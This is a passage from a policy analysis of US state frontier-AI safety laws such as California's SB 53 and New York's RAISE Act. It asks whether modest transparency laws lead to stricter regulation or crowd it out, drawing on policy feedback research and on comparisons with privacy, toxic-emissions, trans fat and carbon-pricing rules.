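| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
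| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, where there is harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to stop deployment | Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk; injunctions | None | Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk; injunctions | No operation without a current disclosure statement |

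The last entry is weaker than it sounds, because the disclosure statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts but involves no judgement about whether a model is safe. A developer that fails to file the statement faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

### Frontier-risk bills that stalled in 2025

Legislators in other states filed bills stricter than SB 53. Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506 would have required large developers to publish safety protocols and hire an outside auditor every year. Rhode Island's H 5224 would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. None of the three reached a vote of a full chamber that year. The Michigan and Illinois bills stayed in committee, and a Rhode Island House committee held H 5224 for further study.

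These failures are only weak evidence that audit and liability provisions keep bills from passing, because when a bill dies without a vote, it is seldom clear which provision was the problem.

### Did transparency or the earlier bill make the difference?

One explanation is that a frontier-risk bill passes once it has become a transparency law. Both governors refused a ban on unsafe releases and signed texts built around published plans. This explains the governors' decisions better than the legislatures', since both legislatures had also passed the stronger bills. The two laws are also not fully independent evidence, because Hochul used California's SB 53 as her model. New York's amended RAISE Act also goes beyond transparency, since it includes a rule-making office.

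Another explanation is that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. Part of this is well documented. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led him to appoint the expert group, whose report supplied the plan for SB 53 and is cited in the act's findings. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's computing threshold, published safety plans and proposal for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Even while vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that it had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats.

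SB 1047 may also have shifted the range of debate, so that a bill that might have looked extreme in 2023 looked moderate in 2025. Anthropic's letter is some evidence of this, because the company presented SB 53 as an improvement on SB 1047. The Assembly committee made a similar comparison, calling SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch". SB 1047's promoters believed it too. On the day of the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a statement released by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener that the bill had "inspired a national movement". Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the new law as the conclusion of a multi-year campaign. But these campaigners had an interest in presenting the veto as progress.

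Circumstances also changed between the two bills. The expert group found that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even in the three months between its draft and its final report. The leading developers had also voluntarily adopted safety plans, which made a duty to publish them easy to accept. For these reasons, a transparency law might have passed in 2025 even if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047.

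Both explanations can be true. SB 1047 may have created the demand for a law, and the governor may have been willing to sign only a transparency bill. But the explanations lead to different advice. If the bill's content made the difference, advocates should draft a modest bill and avoid fighting for a stronger one that will fail. If the earlier bill mattered, the failure of a stronger bill may make a modest one look reasonable, and advocates who begin with the modest bill may end up with an even weaker law.

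Several kinds of evidence could help to separate them:

- **Positions before SB 1047.** If Newsom's office or the leading developers resisted a simple duty to publish safety plans in 2023 and accepted it in 2025, something moved them. If they would have accepted it in 2023, SB 1047 was unnecessary. Letters, emails and interviews could show which.
- **The negotiations of summer 2025.** If the governor's office made removing the audits a condition of signing SB 53, that would support the explanation based on content. If Wiener included the audits partly to have something to give up, that would suggest that asking for more was useful.
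- **Comparisons between states.** Researchers could check whether transparency bills do better where legislators have already debated a stronger one. The comparison would be imperfect, because legislators everywhere could read about SB 1047.
- **Stronger bills that reach a governor.** If governors who accept transparency keep refusing audits and release bans, content matters a great deal. Illinois's audit law of July 2026 already rules out the strictest version of that view, because Governor Pritzker signed a duty that goes beyond publishing a plan.

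## How can one law change the chances of the next?

A failed bill can influence a later one, as SB 1047 may have influenced SB 53, but an enacted law can do so in more ways. It can give people money or duties, put officials to work on a problem, and change what the public knows. In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a study of tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". Andrea Campbell recounts that, a generation later, Theodore Lowi and James Q. Wilson sorted policies into types, each with its own pattern of political mobilisation.

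In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) doubted that a few types of policy could predict so much. A single policy has many features that matter politically, and its effects also depend on the parties and institutions around it. He proposed studying the separate routes by which a law affects later politics.

### Six routes from a law to later politics

Pierson distinguishes two mechanisms. *Resource and incentive effects* occur when a law gives people money, authority or a reason to organise. *Interpretive effects* occur when a law changes what people know or believe. Either kind of effect can influence officials, interest groups or the general public, which makes six routes.

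| Who changes | Resources and incentives | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | They gain staff and skills | They reuse or reject earlier designs |
| Interest groups | They gain benefits to defend, openings to organise, funding or access | They draw lessons, and can see who caused an outcome |
| General public | People make commitments that are costly to reverse | People notice an outcome and connect it to a decision |

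The best-documented way one law affects the next is through interest groups. People who receive a benefit from a law organise to protect it and then ask for more, as Union veterans did after Congress made Civil War pensions more generous. But a law can also lead its opponents to organise. American regulations of the early 1970s covered many industries at once, which made business executives more aware of their common interests and led them to form or revive cross-industry lobbies. Bills on high-risk AI likewise drew the same complaint from employers, lenders and school districts.

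Officials gain skills by carrying out a law, and those skills affect what the government can do next. During the Depression, Sweden's experience with public works helped it adopt job-creation policies, while Britain's administration was better prepared to expand unemployment benefits. Pierson expects this effect mainly where a law requires intrusive and complex oversight. A state office that only receives and files safety plans will therefore learn little, while New York's office under the amended RAISE Act should learn more because it can write rules.

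Officials and advocates also learn from earlier laws when they draft new ones. Pierson cites Hugh Heclo's finding that social insurance, once adopted, came to seem the "natural" answer to other risks to people's income. Earlier laws can also discourage new ones. Middle-class reformers in the United States saw Civil War pensions as a patronage scandal, and this held back wider social spending for decades. Pierson expects learning to matter most when the subject is technical and the decision rests with a few people who are still working out the options. Frontier-risk bills are drafted under all three conditions.

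*Lock-in* can commit the public to a policy. American workers pay for current retirees' pensions, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and its own. A transparency law doesn't commit people to that extent. Voters can also react to a policy's effects, but only if they notice an outcome and can trace it to a government decision and the politicians responsible. Few people read safety plans, and voters are unlikely to notice if a law prevents a catastrophe. Until there is a serious incident, transparency laws are therefore more likely to influence later politics through companies, officials and advocates than through voters.

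Research on mass mobilisation supports the same conclusion. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) summarises two well-known findings. Campbell showed that Social Security helped make older Americans the most politically active age group by giving them resources and more confidence that they could influence politics. Mettler showed that the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education, made its recipients more active citizens. A transparency law gives the public no comparable benefit.

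The theory suggests that early AI laws could matter more than their content would indicate. Pierson expects feedback to be strongest where interest groups are not yet well established, because the first organisations in a field gain an advantage that later rivals struggle to overcome. Groups that specialise in AI safety and firms that audit AI models are new, but technology companies' trade associations are already established, so the advantage of an early start may be smaller than in an entirely new field.

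### Laws that change little, and laws that undo themselves

Many laws produce no noticeable feedback. Campbell, whom Patashnik and Zelizer quote, warned that researchers had mostly studied cases where feedback appeared. Jacobs and Mettler also argue in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that feedback is not universal and that other influences may offset it.

Patashnik and Zelizer trace some failures to how laws are written and passed. Legislators often pass symbolic laws, which let them support a popular cause without imposing the burdens of real change. They may also spread benefits too thinly to create committed supporters. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant for about a dozen distressed cities, but by the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for a share of the same total funding. Other laws deliver their benefits too late, leave opponents'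 sources of power intact, or pass so narrowly that the losing side keeps fighting.

Laws can also fail after they pass if nobody repairs their defects or opponents mislead the public. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and charged the richest beneficiaries up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Congress repealed the law about a year later.

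SB 53 does well on one of these tests, since it passed by wide margins. It does worse on others, because its benefits are spread across the whole public and its opponents kept all their influence. Patashnik and Zelizer think such a law can still last if it changes institutions or gives some businesses a stake in it. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected airlines from competition. Airlines then rebuilt their businesses, and those that could not adapt merged or failed. In 2013 Patashnik and Zelizer saw little sign of a similar change under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, although banks had spent heavily to comply with it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that redesigns its testing around a law has a larger stake in it than one that hires two people to write an annual document.

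*Self-reinforcing feedback* can make a law secure without leading to anything stronger. Some of Medicare's sponsors hoped it would be the first step towards covering other groups. Patashnik and Zelizer note that it became extremely popular but did not lead to that expansion. For people who want strict AI rules, a popular transparency law that companies defend against both repeal and amendment could therefore be worse than an unpopular one.

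*Self-undermining feedback*, which weakened Colorado's 2024 act, can likewise help or hurt them. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argue that it is likely to be very common. Their later work describes three ways it can happen:

- Organised groups suffer losses that they did not expect when the law passed.
- Politicians draw attention to a law's costs, and voters react strongly because they are averse to losses.
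- People become aware of more alternatives to the existing policy.

The first two could get a transparency law repealed, but the third could get it strengthened. If published safety plans turn out to be vague, and another state shows that audits are practical, people dissatisfied with the weaker law may come to support an audit requirement. Daugbjerg and Bazzan's *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining* studies the less hopeful possibility that feedback ends an environmental rule altogether.

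### Sequencing in climate policy

*Sequencing* means choosing an early policy partly for its effect on later ones. Jonas Meckling and colleagues made an influential case for it in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), arguing that governments should support clean energy industries before trying to make polluters pay. CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?* summarises the argument as "carrots buy sticks". The support helps renewable energy companies grow, and those companies join the coalition for climate policy, which can then pass a carbon price that charges polluters for their emissions.

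Their evidence came from 54 countries and smaller jurisdictions that had put a price on carbon by 2013. About two-thirds had first guaranteed a price for renewable power, required utilities to use a minimum share of it, or both, according to E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found a consistent pattern of sequences leading to carbon pricing in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. However, the first sample includes only places with a carbon price, so it omits those that supported renewables and went no further. Governments may also pass the easier policy first whether or not it helps them pass the harder one.

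Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues developed a more general model in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and published it in a journal as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). In their model, the tightest of several barriers limits how strict a policy can be. An early policy loosens that barrier, so the next policy can be stricter, until it meets the next barrier. They describe four kinds of barrier, which have rough counterparts in frontier AI.

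| Barrier | How climate policy loosened it | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | German subsidies helped make solar power cheaper | Outside audits of AI models are new and may be expensive |
| Who gains and who loses | California's renewable energy companies helped defend its climate law in 2010 | Few businesses would profit from stricter AI rules |
| Institutions | California's air quality agency already had expert staff when it took on climate policy | States have few people who can judge a safety plan |
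| Free riding (leaving others to bear the cost) | California linked its carbon market with Quebec's | States fear that companies will move to places without such rules |

Pahle and colleagues also distinguish *ratcheting up*, or making a policy stricter, from *ratcheting out*, or applying it to more industries or places. New York's adoption of most of SB 53 was largely ratcheting out. It shows that a transparency law can spread, but not that it leads to stronger duties.

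They acknowledge that sequencing can go wrong, because an early policy may divert governments from a better one or create groups that defend its flaws. Subsidies are especially hard to remove. Germany's early support for renewables became expensive, and the surcharge on electricity bills that funded it rose from €35.9 to €52.7 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013. Public criticism followed. This self-undermining feedback led the government to repair the policy by changing how it set the subsidies. It later introduced auctions.

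The analogy between climate policy and AI is weakest on interest groups, the point that matters most to the climate theorists. According to Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), the first climate policies should generally concentrate on building new interest groups and converting existing ones. Renewable energy subsidies do this by paying companies that will benefit from stricter rules later. A duty to publish a safety plan includes no such payment, though it may bring some work to lawyers and consultants. An audit requirement would immediately create a market for audits. Sequencing theory therefore supports a modest first law only if it gives some group a reason to want the second. SB 53 lost the provision most likely to do that when legislators removed its audit requirement.

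One state's law can also create supporters in another. *Building Climate Policy in the States* (Trachtman, 2019) suggests that California's renewable energy requirement encouraged wind farms in Wyoming, whose owners could then lobby both the state and federal governments. AI developers also operate across state lines, so a company that has adapted to California's rules may want Congress to adopt the same rules. Trachtman cautions that the evidence for many such effects was only qualitative and anecdotal, but notes that this does not mean the effects are absent.

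### Predictions if transparency laws build towards stronger ones

Either side of the dispute over modest AI laws can use these theories to support its position, unless each side says in advance what evidence would count against it. If transparency laws make stricter regulation more likely, four developments should follow.

| Prediction | How it would help the next law | What would count against it |
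|---|---|---|
| New state expertise | Officials learn to judge safety plans, then propose better rules | The responsible office hires no specialists and contributes nothing to later bills |
| An audit and compliance industry | Firms that sell testing, audits or advice lobby to extend the rules | Developers do the work themselves, or these firms stay out of politics |
| Developers that want rivals bound too | Companies already paying to comply support wider coverage | They seek repeal or exemptions, or accept wider coverage only with a ban on stricter rules |
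| Disclosed facts that justify a new bill | Sponsors cite incidents, broken promises or weak plans | Reports are too vague to use, and sponsors rely on leaks, lawsuits and outside research |

Testing the third prediction requires comparing what companies wanted before and after the law. Anthropic wanted a law that bound its competitors before SB 53 passed, so if it wants one now, SB 53 may not be the reason. Better evidence would be a developer that opposed the law, spent money complying, and then asked for the law to cover its competitors.

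The fourth is harder to interpret, because honest disclosures might show that developers are managing their risks well. Legislators could then reasonably decide against a stricter law. The transparency law would have informed that decision, even though no second law followed.

### Predictions if they crowd out stronger ones

*Crowding out* occurs when a weaker rule reduces the support, attention or legal room for a stronger one. It leads to four different predictions.

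| Prediction | How it would hurt the next law | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied voters | People who know that a safety law exists see less need for another | People told about the law support audits and liability as much as people not told |
| A claim that the matter is settled | Opponents point to the existing law, and legislators turn to other subjects | Stricter bills get as many hearings and votes as before, despite the claim |
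| A weak template | Other states copy the first law, including states that would have gone further | States that borrow the text add substantial duties to it |
| A lower ceiling in federal law | Congress adopts the weak standard and forbids states to exceed it | Congress sets a higher standard, leaves states free to do so, or would have set the same low ceiling anyway |

New York shows why the third prediction is hard to test. Governor Hochul used the text of California's SB 53 to replace the original RAISE Act. If she would otherwise have signed the original, SB 53 crowded out a stronger law. But she might have vetoed it, and New York would then have had no law at all.

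The same law can have effects from both lists. It might train state officials while also reassuring voters, and its net effect would depend on which influence was stronger. Some evidence also fits both lists. If large developers support a national version of SB 53, they may want their rivals bound by the same rules, or they may want to limit what states can demand. Their reaction to an amendment adding audits would help distinguish these motives.

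Predictions also need dates, because otherwise a missing result can be explained as a delay. Feedback may be slow. Patashnik and Zelizer note that Social Security, enacted in 1935, was still politically fragile in the 1940s, and that amendments in 1939 and 1950 did much to secure it. But some AI laws set deadlines that can serve as checkpoints. New York's office must publish its first annual report in 2028. If by then it has no technical staff and nothing useful to say about the law's weaknesses, the prediction about expertise will have failed its first test in New York.

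### Separating feedback from a common cause

The main objection to claims about feedback is that something else may have caused both laws. Suppose public concern about AI rises every year as models become more capable, and a state passes a transparency law when concern is moderate and an audit law when it is high. The first law will appear to have led to the second even if it had no effect. The opposite error is also possible: if concern fades after a scandal, a transparency law passed when concern was at its peak will seem to have blocked the bills that failed later.

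A state's politics can also be the common cause, since a legislature that favours regulation is more likely to pass both laws. A sponsor's plan can be a common cause too. Pierson points out that politicians may choose policies for their later political effects, so a sponsor who always intended to propose audits might start with transparency. Even if the order was deliberate, the first law might have contributed nothing to the second.

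*Difference-in-differences* can remove a shared trend by comparing changes in states that passed a law with changes in similar states that did not. If support for audits rises from 40% to 55% in the first group and from 40% to 50% in the second, the 10-point rise in the second group is the estimated effect of growing concern, and the remaining 5 points in the first group are the estimated effect of the law. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that the law had no effect outside its own state. The second assumption is doubtful for SB 53, because legislators and voters elsewhere heard about it. If SB 53 also raised support in the comparison states, the method would underestimate its effect.

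Researchers could instead compare states where similar bills narrowly passed and narrowly failed, since chance may have decided the outcome. Too few frontier-risk laws exist for this to work well yet, and SB 53 did not pass narrowly. Vetoes could also allow a similar comparison, but governors do not choose which bills to veto at random.

Random assignment would be more convincing. In Mexico, villages randomly selected for the rollout of a cash-transfer programme later had higher voter turnout, and earlier differences between villages are unlikely to explain this. Researchers can't randomly assign AI laws to states, but they can randomly choose which survey respondents to tell about an existing law before asking whether they support audits. This would test the prediction about satisfied voters directly but reveal little about state agencies or auditors.

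For those, detailed case studies are more useful. Pahle and colleagues set three requirements for a claim of sequencing: a barrier existed, the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and a stricter policy followed as a result. Suppose an audit bill fails because no state agency could supervise the auditors. A transparency law then funds specialists, and the sponsor of a second audit bill relies on them to answer that objection. Hearing records, staffing lists and bill drafts could document each step. Campbell's warning applies here too, so researchers would have to study states where a transparency law did not lead to a stricter one.

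Pierson also suggests comparing policies that pursue the same goal by different means. Governments can support farmers' incomes by buying crops, guaranteeing prices or making payments, and each method may produce different interest groups. This comparison suits AI well because California, New York and Illinois have adopted different instruments against the same catastrophic risks. If expertise grows mainly in New York, which has a rule-making office, and an audit lobby grows mainly in Illinois, which requires audits, rising national concern would not easily explain the difference, because concern rose in all three states.

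## What happened in other fields that began with weak rules?

In several fields a weak rule came before a strong one, and in some of them it helped. A labelling rule led food companies to remove most artificial trans fat before the federal government ordered them to remove the rest. Published data on toxic emissions gave legislators a reason to pass pollution laws. But survey experiments have repeatedly found that people support a strong climate policy less when a mild one is available, though an experiment tied to a real referendum found no such effect. In state privacy law, a model that technology companies preferred spread much further than a stricter one.

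### Breach notification and privacy law

California passed the first state data breach law, SB 1386, in 2002. From July 2003 it required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an unauthorised person obtained certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name with a Social Security number. The act did not limit what data a company could collect or require it to protect that data.

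The law had its largest effect outside California. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, revealed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had bought records on about 145,000 people. It wrote first to the affected Californians, because no other state required a notice. Officials elsewhere demanded notices for their own residents, and ChoicePoint then notified people across the country. About twenty states passed notification laws that year, and in 2018 Alabama became the last of the fifty states to pass one.

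Here the first law clearly contributed to the later ones, since it exposed the scandal that legislators in other states responded to. But most of the later laws copied the duty without making it much stricter, so this was largely what climate researchers call ratcheting out. Still, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that notification laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average.

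The link from breach notices to broad privacy law is weaker. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people see and delete the data a company holds about them and refuse its sale, came sixteen years after SB 1386. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter privacy law on the ballot, and legislators passed the act in June 2018 so that he would withdraw his measure. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the political use of Facebook data, had broken three months earlier. SB 1386 probably influenced the part of the act that lets consumers sue for $100 to $750 each over certain breaches that result from poor security. They cannot sue over most other violations.

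Virginia passed a different kind of privacy law in 2021. Reuters reported that year that an Amazon lobbyist had given the sponsor the bill's original text. The law gives people similar rights to see, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. But only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. In 2020, California voters approved a dedicated privacy agency with the power to write rules.

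By the end of 2024, seventeen more states had passed comprehensive privacy laws. All of them used Virginia's basic structure, and none gave consumers a general right to sue. Vermont's legislature passed a bill with a limited right to sue, but the governor vetoed it.

Many of the seventeen states might have had no privacy law without the Virginia model, although it appears to have crowded out a stronger template. Some of them improved on it. Colorado gave its attorney general power to write rules. Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data and limited companies to collecting what they reasonably need to provide a product. Connecticut has amended its act more than once, most recently with the rights over automated decisions in SB 1295. The Virginia model therefore seems to have held back enforcement by consumers more than it held back the duties placed on companies.

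### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The law set no limit on the releases.

Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 1991 that federal and state agencies and outside groups had used the inventory extensively to get laws passed controlling toxic emissions. Some companies had also set goals for cutting their own emissions. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, whose supporters cited the inventory's totals, required standards for 189 toxic air pollutants. But the data also supported a voluntary programme. *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992) describes the EPA's 33/50 initiative,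 which asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995.

Several states went on to require factories that use toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 such states. She calls this approach *management-based regulation*, because the state prescribes neither the method nor the result. SB 53 places a similar requirement on AI developers. Bennear found that plants under these rules reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, so requiring companies to plan can change what they do, even if they write the plans themselves.

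The inventory's public data made stricter state laws easier to argue for where there was already some political demand. GAO's finding shows that advocates used the data, but not that the laws would have failed without it. Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in July 1989, within months of the first national figures, but campaigners had started work on it before those figures came out. New Jersey already had its own right-to-know law in 1983. The same data were also available in states that did nothing, and in 1992 GAO could identify only 10 states with laws promoting reductions in the use of toxic chemicals. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1997) found that few states had considered extending the reports from chemicals released to chemicals used.

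The inventory did this despite serious flaws. GAO testified in 1991 that at least 10,000 of the 30,000 facilities required to report had not done so, that the EPA had penalised few of them, and that nobody had verified most of the data. But the reports gave quantities of named chemicals from named factories, so a journalist could rank the worst polluters in a county and use the next year's figures to check whether they had improved. AI developers' safety plans are mostly prose, and there is no common unit for comparing one company's catastrophic risk with another's.

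### Trans fat labelling

Artificial trans fat comes mainly from partially hydrogenated oils, and eating it raises the risk of heart disease. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered manufacturers to list trans fat on nutrition labels from January 2006. Manufacturers could still use any amount, and a product with less than half a gram per serving could be labelled as having none.

Many companies changed their recipes rather than print a high trans fat figure on the label. The FDA later estimated that average trans fat intake fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, and attributed much of the drop to the label and the new recipes. In 2015 it decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and most companies had to stop adding them by June 2018.

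The label probably made the later decision easier by reducing its cost. Manufacturers had found and tested substitutes, so fewer of them had much to lose, and nobody could plausibly argue that popular foods required the oils. This fits the climate researchers' account of an early policy that reduces the obstacles to a stricter one.

Restaurants had no such labels. In 2005 New York City's health department asked the city's restaurants to voluntarily stop using trans fat. About half of them used it before the campaign, and about half still did a year later. The city then restricted it in December 2006, and California passed a statewide restaurant law in 2008. The voluntary campaign's failure helped the case for a strict rule because inspectors had measured trans fat use before and after.

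These local laws also helped lead to the federal decision, so the label was only part of the cause. Growing medical evidence contributed to all of these measures. Denmark capped artificial trans fat in food in 2003 without requiring a label.

### When disclosure changes conduct

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares a range of disclosure rules, including those on toxic chemicals and nutrition. In the *action cycle* it describes, people receive information they can understand when they are making a decision, and they choose differently because of it. The organisation that disclosed the information then notices their new choices and changes its conduct in response. If any step fails, disclosure may have little effect.

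Los Angeles restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows, so diners see a single letter just before they decide where to eat, and a restaurant with a C can link its empty tables to the grade. Trans fat labels work in much the same way, except that many manufacturers changed their recipes before shoppers could react. A breach notice arrives too late for people to protect the lost data by choosing another company. Often they can't leave the company anyway, since few of the people in ChoicePoint's files had ever dealt with it directly. The notices probably influenced companies more through embarrassment, lawsuits and the cost of sending the letters than through lost customers.

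Fung, Graham and Weil also asked why some disclosure rules improve over time while others weaken. Companies bear the cost of disclosure and have good reason to resist it, while the benefits are spread over many users who are not organised. A rule tends to get stronger when some group represents those users and at least some companies gain from better disclosure. Environmental organisations represented the users of the toxics inventory. The most likely readers of AI safety plans are officials, journalists, safety researchers, insurers and large business customers, and only some of them can make a developer lose money.

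### What came before carbon prices

Carbon pricing offers more cases than any single disclosure law. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022), a longer working paper behind a published article, sorts national climate policies into eight types, such as regulations, subsidies, public information and voluntary agreements. It records when each country first used each type in each of six parts of its economy.

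Fifteen countries in the sample had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In 12 of them, carbon pricing tended to come after all seven other types of climate policy. If the order were random, it would come last in about two of the 15. But the cases are not independent, because Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all got their carbon price through the European Union's trading system. The sample also leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because the data on their other policies were incomplete. They were among the first countries to price carbon, through taxes that began around 1990, when they had fewer other climate policies, so including them might have weakened the pattern.

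The researchers also scored each country from 0 to 48 by how many combinations of policy type and economic sector it had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year scored about 11 points higher than countries that did not. Adopters with higher scores also tended to start with a higher price, though this result was less robust. This is consistent with the idea that earlier policies make stricter ones possible.

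The link between earlier climate policies and the adoption of carbon pricing doesn't prove that the first led to the second. The link weakened when the researchers accounted for other differences between countries, and they do not treat it as necessarily causal. A government that already intends to price carbon may introduce subsidies first to ease the impact, in which case the plan for carbon pricing caused the subsidies.

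The sequence was also slow. The average time between a country's first use of other policies and its carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to about 18 in Canada. Later adopters needed fewer policies before they priced carbon, perhaps because technology had become cheaper and they could learn from other countries. A state that follows others in regulating AI might save time for the same reasons, but developers release many generations of AI models in even five years.

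### Experiments on crowding out

Companies can also try to prevent regulation by adopting mild rules of their own. In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described voluntary programmes in which firms limited their own pollution to voters, environmental activists and government officials, and measured their support for stricter government rules. Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

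That last result is especially relevant to frontier AI, because a handful of developers can all sign the same commitment far more easily than thousands of factories can join a voluntary programme. The experiments with activists and officials are also relevant, because few voters will follow a bill on frontier models.

*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews experiments that tested a mild public policy against a strong one. The mild policies were *nudges*, which steer people's choices without restricting them. In the best-known series, researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could also choose a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. These participants could adopt both policies.

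In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, and 55% did when the nudge was also available. When the experiment was repeated with about 400 people, support fell less, from 72% to 63%, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, which described the tax as more costly, support fell from 45% to 26%. Offering an unrelated nudge on retirement savings did not change support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

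The order of the decisions also mattered. Support for the tax was 61% when people decided on it first, but only 43% when they decided on the nudge first. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Expertise evidently does little to prevent the drop in support for the tax. When the researchers repeated this with 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on policy, support for the tax was 76% in one order and 59% in the other.

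In a final experiment, 60% of people supported the tax after considering the nudge. When the researchers first pointed out that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, 72% supported the tax, and support for the nudge did not fall significantly. People seem to have treated the nudge as a substitute for the tax partly because they overestimated the nudge's effect.

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) studied private action instead. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan urged households to save electricity. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan and asked a randomly chosen half to mark on a checklist the energy-saving actions they had taken. Those people were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual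 solutions to big issues*. The effect was larger among people who had done more, whatever their political ideology. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect.

Werfel attributes people's opposition to the tax to a feeling that they had already made enough progress. A separate test of whether they opposed it because they felt morally good about themselves was inconclusive. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) used a similar design in farming and also found crowding out after respondents had thought about cheap ways to reduce emissions.

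### Did the effects last, and did they reach real votes?

Most of these experiments measured survey answers, usually within minutes of people reading about the milder measure, so the effect may not last until an election. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, tried instead to raise Americans' support for a carbon tax by showing them short videos. Support rose at first, but the gain faded after several months. Support that a checklist has lowered may recover too, unless something keeps reminding people of the milder measure. An enacted law might do that, because its defenders can mention it whenever someone proposes a stricter one.

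The closest test of crowding out in a real campaign comes from Switzerland, which held a referendum on a climate law in June 2023. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, surveyed 2,051 people in the weeks before the vote. Each participant chose how to invest 1,000 Swiss francs in two real funds, and the researchers carried out the choices of ten people picked at random. Half of the participants learned that one fund was a climate fund. All of them could then give part of any payout to the campaign for or against the law.

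When people knew what the climate fund was, 76% chose it, compared with 30% when they didn't. But they did not become less willing to support the law. The average net donation to the campaign in favour was 35.1 francs in the group that knew about the fund and 31.2 francs in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Raiffeisen, a Swiss bank, helped pay for the study, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

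They later ran a similar experiment in the United Kingdom, tied to a campaign in Parliament. Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues conclude in *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) that the evidence from both countries rejects the idea that green investing reduces political support for climate policy, and suggests that it modestly increases support. Ramelli said in the University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026) that most people see green investing as a complement to climate policy.

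This is better evidence about political behaviour than a hypothetical vote, because people were giving up money they might actually receive, in a campaign they had been hearing about for weeks. The campaign may also explain why the result differs, since many participants had probably made up their minds about the law by then, while few people have settled views on an imaginary carbon tax. Few people have settled views on frontier AI bills either, so the earlier experiments may better predict how the public would react to them.

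Another Swiss vote shows how a mild rule can compete with a strict one. In November 2020 the Swiss voted on a law that would have made companies liable for some harms to people and the environment abroad. Parliament had already prepared a milder law, mainly about reporting, to take effect if voters rejected the stricter one. Peter (2021), in *No liability regulations for Swiss multinationals*, reports that 50.7% of voters supported the stricter law, but it failed because it won only nine of 26 cantons. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, found that voluntary commitments could reduce demand for laws on how companies behave in other countries. Nobody can tell how many voters the milder law reassured, but the popular vote was so close that even a small effect could have mattered in the cantons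 that were nearly tied.

### How much do these fields resemble frontier AI?

None of these fields matches frontier AI closely.

| Field | How visible the harm was | Who had to act | What followed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Victims received letters | Nearly every business | The same duty in all states after 16 years |
| Toxic emissions | Reported by weight for each factory | About 30,000 facilities | Stricter laws in some states within a few years |
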